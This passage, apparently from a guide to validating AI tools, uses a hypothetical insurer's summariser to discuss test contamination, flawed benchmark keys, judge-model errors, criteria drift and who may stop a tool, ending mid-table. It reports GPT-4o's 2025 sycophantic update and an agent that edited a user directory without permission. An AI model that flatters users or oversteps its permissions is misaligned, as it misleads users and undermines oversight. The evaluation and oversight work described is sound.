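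Some results will change even if the tool has not. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second. Although the totals were similar, its verdict changed on seven of the problems. Kübler and colleagues explain that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request alongside different requests, because tiny rounding errors accumulate. This can happen even with the model's deliberate randomness switched off.

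McNemar's test allows for these random changes because they should go in both directions about equally often. But someone who only counts changed cases may raise a false alarm. The insurer can run the old version twice to learn how many changes to expect by chance. It can also run each case several times and score the most common result, though it should still count 300 cases run three times as 300 cases.

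The insurer should not decide on the p-value alone. If the 18 new errors include three very large claims that the old version always got right, the insurer has good reason to refuse the update, whatever the p-value is. Reading the 18 summaries may also reveal a common cause, such as a new difficulty with translated documents, which the vendor may be able to fix.

### Old cases and repeated tuning

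A test set becomes less useful as the work changes. If the insurer built its set in June, before it added the contractor exclusion described earlier, a tool that never mentions contractors will keep its old score. An outdated set can also make the score too low, if a reference answer still requires a fact that no longer matters.

To prevent this, the insurer can review the answers whenever its policy terms change and replace a quarter of the random cases every three months. After each replacement, it has to run both versions of the tool on the revised set. If it compared the old version's score on the June cases with the new version's score on the September cases, it could not tell whether a difference came from the tool or from the claims.

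Staff can also make a score misleading by using the test set to improve the tool. Suppose they try ten equally good prompts, and any two give different results on 8% of the 300 cases. Through luck alone, the highest score will be, on average, nearly two percentage points above the mean of all ten. If staff adopt that prompt and report its score, they will expect an improvement they won't get.

Staff can fix this by keeping a practice set, which they run as often as they like while they adjust the prompt, and a main set, which they run only when they have chosen a version. Cases retired from the main set can go into the practice set. The insurer should also log every run of the main set, because the same problem returns if staff keep making changes until a version passes.

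### Models that have seen the answers

A model may score well because its training data included the test cases, which researchers call contamination. Contamination raises the score without making the model better at new cases.

One example is SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks. Each task asks a model to fix a problem in real software, and automatic tests that the model can't see check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave both for one task when given only the task's identification number.

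OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the task never mentioned. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which software release had introduced that option. The audit gives strong evidence that contamination occurred but does not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

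The vendor could train on the insurer's claim files even though they are not on the public internet. If handlers correct summaries inside the tool, the vendor may also receive those corrections, which amount to an answer key. The insurer can look for contamination by comparing the tool's accuracy on test claims from before and after the model's training. A much lower score on the newer claims is a warning sign, although those claims may just be harder. If an older version of the tool does equally well on both groups, difficulty is a less likely explanation. Regularly adding new claims to the test set limits the effect of any contamination.

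### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key can lower the score by requiring something unnecessary, so that good outputs fail, or raise it by omitting something important, so that bad outputs pass.

The key to SWE-bench Verified contained many errors even though three experts had reviewed each task in 2024. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each, and a further team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

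| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | A solution fails unless it contains a function with a name the task never gives |
| The tests check for things the task did not ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one problem, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It still amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of the remaining "failures" were probably correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs the same test, also labels the set "Flawed".

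OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five for each task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

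Some of these faults raised scores. The engineers named weak tests, which can pass an incomplete solution, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20% of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may do this by solving an unclear task well or by producing a bad solution that the tests fail to catch.

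The insurer's key is likely to contain fewer errors, because experienced handlers write it for this purpose. OpenAI notes that the tests in both coding sets came from ordinary software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change. But even a few errors can matter. Suppose the insurer rereads the files for the 24 cases that changed between versions, and finds that in four of the 18 apparent new errors, the key was wrong and the new version was right. The old version had matched the wrong key, so these four cases are really improvements. The count becomes 14 changes for the worse and 10 for the better:

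(14 − 10)² ÷ (14 + 10) = 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67

The p-value is now about 0.41, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points instead of four, so little evidence remains that the new version is worse.

The insurer should therefore check the key for every case whose result changed before it rejects an update. This includes cases that went from fail to pass, since rereading only the apparent failures would favour the new version. The insurer should also reread a random sample of the cases that both versions passed, because a key that wrongly accepts bad summaries won't flag them as failures. Its reviewers could follow OpenAI's engineers, who judged each task themselves before they saw the automatic analysis and referred disagreements for further review.

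## Why language models are hard to validate against a fixed specification

The answer key for the insurer's test set lists what a summary must include for each of 300 claims. The insurer has no such list for any other claim, and can't write one without reading the file. This difficulty is part of a broader argument about validating language tools:

1. Validation compares a tool's behaviour with a specification fixed in advance.
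2. Language tools take open-ended inputs, and most inputs have many acceptable outputs.
3. People settle what is acceptable partly by seeing outputs.
4. The model and its responses change.

If all four premises are true, passing such a validation once does not show that the tool will be acceptable in use. A deployer that tests a tool only before buying it would then have very little evidence that the tool is acceptable.

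### Whether validation needs a fixed specification

The hypothetical bank can write a specification for its loan-default model before it makes any loans. For example, it could require that actual defaults in each risk band not exceed the prediction by more than 15%. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies similarly describe validation as evaluating whether models "perform as expected", and they advise developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose.

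However, the agencies allow for the standard to change. They write that validation can "inform judgments about acceptable performance ranges", so a bank may revise its limits after seeing results, and they expect monitoring to continue after the model is in use. The premise is therefore true of a single validation exercise, which needs some standard to test against, but bank practice as a whole is more flexible. In any case, the agencies exclude generative AI from this guidance.

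### Trying to specify a good summary

Suppose the insurer specifies that each summary must contain "every fact material to the decision". In the burst-pipe claim, the policy excludes water damage after a home has been empty for 30 days. This home had been empty for 47, so that fact is clearly material.

A tool that copied the whole file would meet this specification. To prevent that, the insurer could set a limit of 150 words, but the material facts of a complicated claim might not fit. The insurer would then need a rule for which facts to drop, but the right choice differs from claim to claim.

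Whether a fact is material also depends on the other facts. Suppose the policy waives the exclusion if someone checks the home every week, and the file contains a letter from a neighbour who did. The letter is decisive, but it would be irrelevant if the claimant had been living in the home. To know which facts are material, someone has to work out what the decision should be, which is the task the summary was supposed to make easier.

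Wording also causes problems. "The home was unattended for part of the winter" is true, but it would not tell a handler that the exclusion might apply. The plumber gave no cause for the burst, and one handler may want the summary to point this out while another considers it clutter. A competent handler could settle any of these questions for one file in a few minutes, but the insurer would need a rule that settles them for future files.

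Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is right, such as a calculator for checking a sum. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if they have no oracle, or if working out the right output is too difficult to be practical. A senior handler with ten minutes to read the file can act as an oracle for the insurer's summaries, but consulting one 4,000 times a week is impractical.

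Even with a model answer for each claim, software could not do the job instead. Five facts can appear in 120 different orders, and if each has three natural wordings, there are 29,160 summaries with the same content. A program that compared text with the model answer would reject nearly all of them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers who describe a "Key Problem": there is no automatic way to determine whether two outputs mean the same thing. Language models can estimate whether they do, but someone then has to check the estimates.

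Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build or assess products that use language models. One of them, who worked on a voice system for cars, had watched people try it while thinking aloud. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and felt the system had done what they wanted. A specification based on the developers' expectations would have rejected an output that the user was happy with.

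### Criteria that change as people see outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners building automatic checks for a language model. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each tweet. Participants graded its outputs as good or bad, and the researchers' software chose the checks that best matched those grades.

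In a study by Shankar and colleagues, two of the nine participants began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun, and gave a bad grade to any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Five participants wanted to add new criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not thought of. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

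Each participant had at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Anyone new to a task will refine their criteria at first, so the study can't show whether the participants' criteria would have settled after a month. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because the participants were adapting them to the behaviour of a particular model. Claims handlers would probably start with firmer criteria, since they have read colleagues' notes for years. But they may have no settled view on errors their colleagues rarely make, such as inventing a plausible cause of damage.

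Practitioners outside the laboratory work in a similar way. Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed start with informal "vibe checks", trying the system and forming an impression of its outputs. One kept a list of what they liked and disliked over time and turned it into explicit criteria. The researchers argue that such checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable tools, not a sign of poor method. That seems right for discovering criteria, but a gut feeling is a poor way to estimate an error rate.

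People's standards may also keep changing after they have formed them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so the group's standard may not have moved at all. Individuals were inconsistent, and one person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. Yet the weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same, so the study is better evidence of noisy grading than of drifting standards.

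*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that people's standards change. The study used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and can choose one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. It covered 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it went up for every pair.

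People's preferences between the models were much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Better models were appearing throughout, so voters may have come to expect more.

Harder questions could also have made the answers worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not read the questions, but the trend remained when they adjusted for difficulty and when they looked only at easy questions in English. They also identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. These limits cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the direction of the trend. At the insurer, handlers who use better AI tools at home may start to reject summaries they would have accepted in the spring. Reports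 of wrong summaries would then rise even if the summariser had not changed.

### How the model and its answers change

A language model can give different answers to the same input, and Rao and colleagues warn that the differences range from subtle to vast. Suppose the summariser leaves out the exclusion in one in ten runs on the burst-pipe file. A single test run has a 90% chance of missing this fault, and five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A pass on one test case is therefore only a sample of what the tool might do with it.

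Small differences in wording can also affect the answer. In slides from a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a test result may reflect how the tester phrased the question more than any lasting property of the model. The insurer can keep the wording of its own instructions constant, but it can't control how claimants word their letters.

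Vendors also change the model itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of this, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went...*, Confino (2023) reported that accuracy on one test, which asked whether a number was prime, fell from 98% to 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, then pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". By their account, neither version could do the task, and the apparent collapse was a change in the model's usual guess. The study's programming test had a similar flaw. It failed any answer that contained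 text besides the program, without checking whether the program was correct.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later reported less extreme figures in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from others was 84% in March and 51% in June. They attributed part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less willing to reason step by step when asked. The 84% figure is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that the March version was only guessing, so the dispute about the model's ability was not fully settled.

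Both sides agreed that the model's behaviour had changed, which is enough to cause trouble for a deployer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a customer's working methods can fail even if the model could still do the task with different instructions. A user quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* said he had learned to trust a certain kind of behaviour and built an application on it, which broke when the behaviour changed without his knowledge. The programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Later evidence from Chatbot Arena fits his explanation. But he also complained that the model was changing in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

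A newer version of a model does not differ from its predecessor in a predictable direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer models are harsher critics by having successive versions of three models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on examples made for the test, but much less clearly so on the main set of proposals. Mistral Small became only slightly more lenient on average, but its newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when the researchers picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed. A deployer that compared only the average scores would have missed this more serious problem.

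### Narrowing the task and pinning the version

The insurer can avoid much of the specification problem by having the tool fill in a form instead of writing a free summary. The form could have fields for the date of loss, the excess, the total repair cost and the dates when nobody was living in the home. Each field has one right answer in most files, so software can compare the tool's entries with an answer key. But a form has no place for a fact nobody anticipated, and if the insurer adds a box for "anything else that matters", that box raises the same specification problem as the free summary.

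The insurer can also restrict which files the tool receives. Files with translated documents make up 5% of its work but half of the wrong summaries. Withholding them from the tool would cut the tool's error rate from 2% to about 1%. Handlers would have to summarise those 200 files themselves. At 13 minutes each, that would take about 43 hours a week, or a little over two hours per handler.

Pinning means using a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. This prevents most silent updates, and the insurer can ask its vendor to pin the model. A pinned model may still behave differently if the provider changes the hidden instructions it receives or limits the length of its answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to allow for this when they analysed models with fixed versions.

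Providers also retire old versions. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them available for only a few months. An insurer that runs a model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely but has to maintain it. For everyone else, pinning means that the model changes on a known date rather than without notice, so the deployer can rerun its test set beforehand. Pinning has no effect on changes in the claims or the policy terms.

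### Properties that every output must have

The insurer can list properties that every acceptable summary must have, even if it can't say what makes a summary good. Software can check these properties on all 4,000 summaries a week without a correct answer to compare each one with. The table shows five such checks applied to the burst-pipe summary, which included a made-up frozen pipe and left out the phone call about the empty home.

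| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Every amount is in the file, or is the sum or difference of amounts that are | Pass |
| Every date is in the file | Pass |
| The summary has no more than 150 words | Pass |
| Any cause of damage comes with a quotation that is in the file | Fail |
| The summary cites every phone note, or gives a reason for leaving it out | Fail |

The last two checks expose both errors, but only because someone already knew that the tool invents causes and overlooks phone notes. A summary can pass all five checks and still be wrong, for instance by citing the phone note but leaving out the number of days. The checks form a partial specification, which can show that an output is unacceptable but not that it is acceptable.

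Teams can find useful properties by starting from the harm they want to prevent. A data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues first identifies what must not happen, then works out which hazards could lead to it, and turns those hazards into requirements, each with its own test. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. Many other teams in the study could see that something was wrong but could not tell whether the cause was the instructions, the selection of documents or the model.

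This approach suits AI agents particularly well, because a deployer can forbid an action without knowing the best way to do the task. Wang and colleagues define a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. The agent that renamed its own chat account had no permission to edit the user directory, so a check on permitted actions would have caught the edit immediately, regardless of how the rest of the task went. The insurer could likewise block any payment above £500 that a handler has not approved and any email to an address that is not in the claim file.

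Even simple properties depend on interpretation. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues all wanted a rule against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another that it should write "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which only checked for the symbol and so did what the second participant wanted but not the first.

### Testing how outputs change when inputs do

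Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, lets a tester detect errors without knowing the right outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 142.8 degrees. If a program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong.

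The insurer could take the burst-pipe file and make these changes:

| Change to the file | Expected effect on the summary |
|---|---|
| Put the documents in a different order | Same facts |
| Reword the phone note without changing its meaning | Same facts |
| Give the claimant a different name | Only the name changes |
| Move the date the home became empty, so that it was empty for 12 days | The summary gives the new period |
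| Replace a scanned note with typed text | Same facts |

If the tool leaves out the phone note, changing the number of days will not change the summary, and the test will expose the omission. If the omitted fact appears once the note is typed, the fault is probably in how the tool reads scans. Rickman's study of care records used the same method, swapping each person's gender and comparing the two summaries.

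These tests expose inconsistency, so they miss errors that the tool makes every time. A tool that ignores all phone notes will pass the tests that reorder the documents and change the name. The expected effect of a change can also be wrong. If the claimant shares a name with a builder in the file, changing the claimant's name may remove a real connection.

The tool's summaries can vary even when the files don't change, which complicates the results. Suppose the insurer runs 200 unchanged files twice, and the two summaries differ in a material fact for 6 of them. It then reorders the documents in another 200 similar files, and 18 of the summaries change in a material fact. About 6 of those differences would probably have occurred anyway, but the other 12 are unlikely to be due to chance. Without the first comparison, the insurer would have attributed all 18 to the order of the documents. Someone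 also has to decide whether two differently worded summaries contain the same facts, which is much easier if the tool fills in a form.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces the question "Is this a good summary?" with several narrower ones. For a water-damage claim, the scorer might check whether the summary says if the home was occupied, whether it names an unsupported cause, and whether the total is correct. Two people are more likely to agree on these answers than on an overall grade, and their disagreements show which questions need clearer wording.

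Adding up points can hide serious errors. If a rubric has ten items worth one point each, a summary that omits the decisive exclusion scores nine, while one with two trivial faults scores eight. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues distinguished between criteria where some failure is tolerable and those that an output "must absolutely pass". The insurer could likewise fail any summary that omits an exclusion, whatever its total.

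The insurer will have to revise its rubric as handlers encounter new kinds of error. It should then rescore some old summaries with the new version so that it can compare results from before and after the revision.

Rescoring can also show whether the scorers have become stricter. Each quarter, the insurer could mix the same 200 old summaries with the new ones, without telling the scorers which are which. If the scorers failed 20 of the old ones in spring and 32 in autumn, their standard has probably tightened by about six percentage points. The insurer can allow for this before it concludes that the tool has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a similar correction on Chatbot Arena. They used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become. Correcting for this reduced the average monthly rise for a given model from 1.40 points to 0.19.

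Asking which of two summaries is better may avoid much of the problem, since preferences between models were steadier than judgments of whether answers were good enough. But the insurer also needs to know whether the better summary is acceptable, which a comparison can't show.

### Judge models and their errors

A judge model can apply a rubric to every summary at little cost. Its mistakes matter more than they may seem to, because wrong summaries are rare. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the wrong summaries and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. In a typical week at the insurer, the results would be:

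| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Correct summaries | 196 | 3,724 | 3,920 |
| Total | 260 | 3,740 | 4,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of all summaries, more than three times the true error rate, and three in four of its flags are false. The flags still help staff choose which summaries to check. A handler who checked the 260 flagged summaries against their files could find up to 64 errors, compared with about five in 260 summaries chosen at random, but the work would take 43 hours a week.

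If the insurer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the flags to the true error rate:

error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here, that gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

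The formula needs an accurate false-flag rate. Suppose the insurer believes this rate is 5% but it is really 4%. The judge will flag 5.5% of summaries, and the formula will give an error rate of 0.7%. If the false-flag rate is 6%, the formula will give 3.3%. An error in the catch rate affects the estimate less. If the judge catches 70% of wrong summaries instead of 80%, the estimate falls only to 1.7%.

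To measure a false-flag rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 1,800 correct summaries. If they chose those summaries at random from the tool's output, they could estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 points by counting the errors they found, without a judge. The formula therefore saves work only if the insurer can reuse the measured rates for many weeks. The method described earlier, in which auditors check a fresh random sample and correct the judge's average, takes more work each time but doesn't rely on old measurements.

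Reusing the rates is risky because they can change. If the tool's error rate doubles to 4%, the judge will flag about 320 summaries a week instead of 260. It will also flag about 320 if the tool is no worse but the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. This could happen if a vendor update made the summaries shorter and the judge is more likely to flag short ones by mistake. Only a person who reads some of the flagged summaries can tell which has happened.

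Real checks can be much less accurate than the 80% and 5% in this example. Shankar and colleagues tested a combination of checks written in code and checks that used a judge model. On summaries of medical consultations, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% but wrongly failed 39%. The models were from 2023, and current judges may well do better. A deployer still has to measure the accuracy of its own checks, since it varied so much between these two sets of outputs.

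### Calibrating a judge on human labels

To calibrate a judge, people label a sample of outputs, and the deployer adjusts the judge's scores to match the labels. In 2024, Agus Sudjianto and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for banks that use language models to answer questions from a fixed set of documents. They convert automatic scores into probabilities that agree with human judgements, then use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to express how uncertain each result is.

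Calibration assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful when several answers are reasonable. Suppose auditors label 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are clearly wrong and 40 are borderline. If they have to choose between "right" and "wrong", they might label half of the borderline cases wrong, bringing the total labeled wrong to 40. A judge that flags 16 of the 20 clear errors and accepts every borderline case will then appear to catch only 40% of errors, although it catches 80% of the clear ones.

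Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined this problem using five commercial models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for reasonable disagreement. They suggest letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. The insurer could give its auditors a third option, "acceptable either way", and leave those cases out when calculating the judge's catch rate.

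Using a second AI judge to check the first may not replace human labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns that judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, for instance by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

Calibration also holds only while the judge is unchanged. The updates that Zhang and Yang studied would have invalidated earlier calibrations, and changing the judge's instructions can do the same. *Who Drifted* reports that a stricter scoring prompt lowered one judge's ratings of summaries by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's method for telling a change in the judge from a change in the tool cost about 64% as much as having a stronger model score everything. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the cases where the tool got worse.

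### Which parts of the argument survive

Free text can still have many acceptable versions, but this affects less of the insurer's work than it first seemed to. Dates, sums and policy terms can go into a form with one right answer each, and property tests can rule out many bad summaries without defining a good one. The remaining difficulty is judging which other facts matter. A mistake there can leave a decisive fact out of the summary, so the insurer can't treat that judgement as a minor issue.

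Shifting criteria would be a bigger problem if people's standards changed at random. In the Duke study, people's priorities were stable, and Chatbot Arena users' preferences between models were also stable, at least in 2024. The insurer can measure a general rise in strictness by rescoring old summaries, but it can't prepare for a new kind of error this way, because none of the old summaries contain it.

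Pinning the version makes changes to the model much less of a problem for validation, as long as that version stays available. Random variation remains, but the insurer can measure it with repeated runs.

The conclusion holds, though it isn't unique to language models. The bank's default model would have passed validation on branch loans, but it still failed when brokers began to send in applications. The bank could keep the same standard because a default meant the same thing for both kinds of loan, while the insurer may have to revise its standard as well as repeat its tests. If 294 of 300 summaries pass, the insurer can say that one version of the tool, on those claims, met the criteria its handlers had written by then. A handler may later notice a problem that the rubric doesn't mention and add a new criterion.

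## Reporting a suspected failure and stopping the tool

A handler who notices a problem that no rubric covers has only a suspicion at first. Before the insurer can act on it, other people have to see the evidence and find out how many cases the problem affects.

Suppose a handler opens the file for a storm-damage claim. In a second email, the claimant withdrew the claim for a broken fence because a neighbour had agreed to pay for it, but the AI summary covers only the first email and still includes the fence.

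### Recording and reproducing the failure

The handler should save the evidence before correcting anything:

| Item | Entry | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim number and copies of both emails | The file changes as new documents arrive |
| Output | The whole summary, uncorrected | A correction may overwrite it |
| Version | 4.3 | It links the failure to the change log |
| Time | 11 November, 10:20 | The vendor can find the request in its logs |
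| Expected answer | The fence is no longer part of the claim (second email) | Someone else can judge whether the handler is right |

The claims quality lead, who receives these reports, runs the same file five more times. The lead has to use the same version and settings as the handler. The summary omits the second email in four of the runs, so the fault is not a one-off. Five correct runs would not have disproved the report, because an intermittent fault can easily fail to appear in that many.

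### One error or a pattern

About 400 of the insurer's 4,000 weekly files contain more than one email from the claimant. The quality lead has auditors check 50 randomly chosen recent summaries of these files and 50 summaries of other files. The sample excludes the storm-damage claim because the handler reported it for having a wrong summary.

| Files | Wrong summaries | Right summaries |
|---|---|---|
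| With more than one email | 9 | 41 |
| Others | 1 | 49 |

If the tool were equally accurate on both kinds of file, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The lead can therefore treat the problem as a pattern. If the check had found no pattern, the lead would still keep the report, because a similar one next month could change that conclusion.

### Restricting the tool and reviewing past decisions

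The insurer can stop using the tool for files with more than one email before anyone knows why it fails on them. Handlers then read those 400 files themselves, which takes 67 hours a week, or a little over three hours per handler.

Suspending the tool altogether would be far more disruptive. Reading all 4,000 files would take 667 of the office's 800 working hours, leaving two minutes per claim for decisions and phone calls. A backlog would build up within days. The insurer should therefore plan for manual work in advance, including which claims to handle first (a flooded home before a broken fence) and where to find extra staff.

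According to the change log, the vendor installed version 4.3 on Monday 2 November. If the restriction starts on the evening of Friday 13 November, the tool will have summarised about 800 affected files in those two weeks. At an error rate of 18%, about 144 of the summaries would be wrong, but the sample is small, so the number could be anywhere from 70 to 250. Auditors should also check some files from October, in case the fault is older than the update.

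Rereading all 800 files would take 133 hours. The insurer should start with claims it refused or reduced, because those customers may not know anything went wrong. Some handlers will have caught the omission before deciding, so the insurer will probably find fewer wrong decisions than wrong summaries.

### Who can stop the tool, and when

Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand when they need to act and have enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

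A handler should be free to ignore the tool on any claim without asking. The quality lead, or a deputy when the lead is away, could be allowed to suspend it for one type of file for up to five working days. A group would decide on longer suspensions and on any restart. It would include someone independent of the purchase who has the standing to provide what bank supervisors call "effective challenge". Stopping should be easier than restarting because a premature restart puts wrong summaries back in front of 20 people, whereas a needless pause leads to some overtime.

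Like the bank, the insurer should agree on its threshold beforehand, since the people deciding during a failure will also be worried about a backlog. It might agree to suspend the tool for any type of file where more than 5 of 50 checked summaries (10%) are wrong. The 9 errors found in 50 exceed that limit, so the lead can act the same day without an argument. A tool with a true error rate of 2% would almost never exceed it. A single unauthorised payment could be enough to justify suspending an agent.

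A numerical threshold works only for problems that people have thought to measure, so someone also needs the authority to stop a tool based on their own judgement, even when the figures look good.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

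OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the company launched a model update, its automated evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response. By Sunday 27 April it had seen the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

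The favourable results were weaker evidence than they appeared. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and people often like being agreed with, so users might have rated the update highly whether it was helpful or merely flattering. The ratings were not an independent check on sycophancy and may even have helped cause it, since OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the training.

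OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good. It did not say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how much weight such unease deserves. OpenAI could sensibly have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, then measured those problems before launching.

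### Complaints before measurements at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

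The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

Some invented complaint rates show why the early reports were easy to miss. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of answers from the wrong server. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%. When 16% do, it reaches 2.4%, which is much easier to notice.

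The fault also affected people unevenly, which could not be seen from the average. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The other two faults, which began on 25 and 26 August, had different symptoms. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Together, the reports looked like random deterioration. Sorting them by model, date and type of error would have given someone a better chance of separating the causes.

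Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so user reports gave engineers evidence they could not easily get elsewhere.

The third fault was hard to reproduce because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model as a precaution. This was reasonable because reversing it had little downside and they had already confirmed the fault on another model.

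### The same problem in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similar problem in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. The cause was again three overlapping changes, this time in the product rather than the underlying models.

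Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
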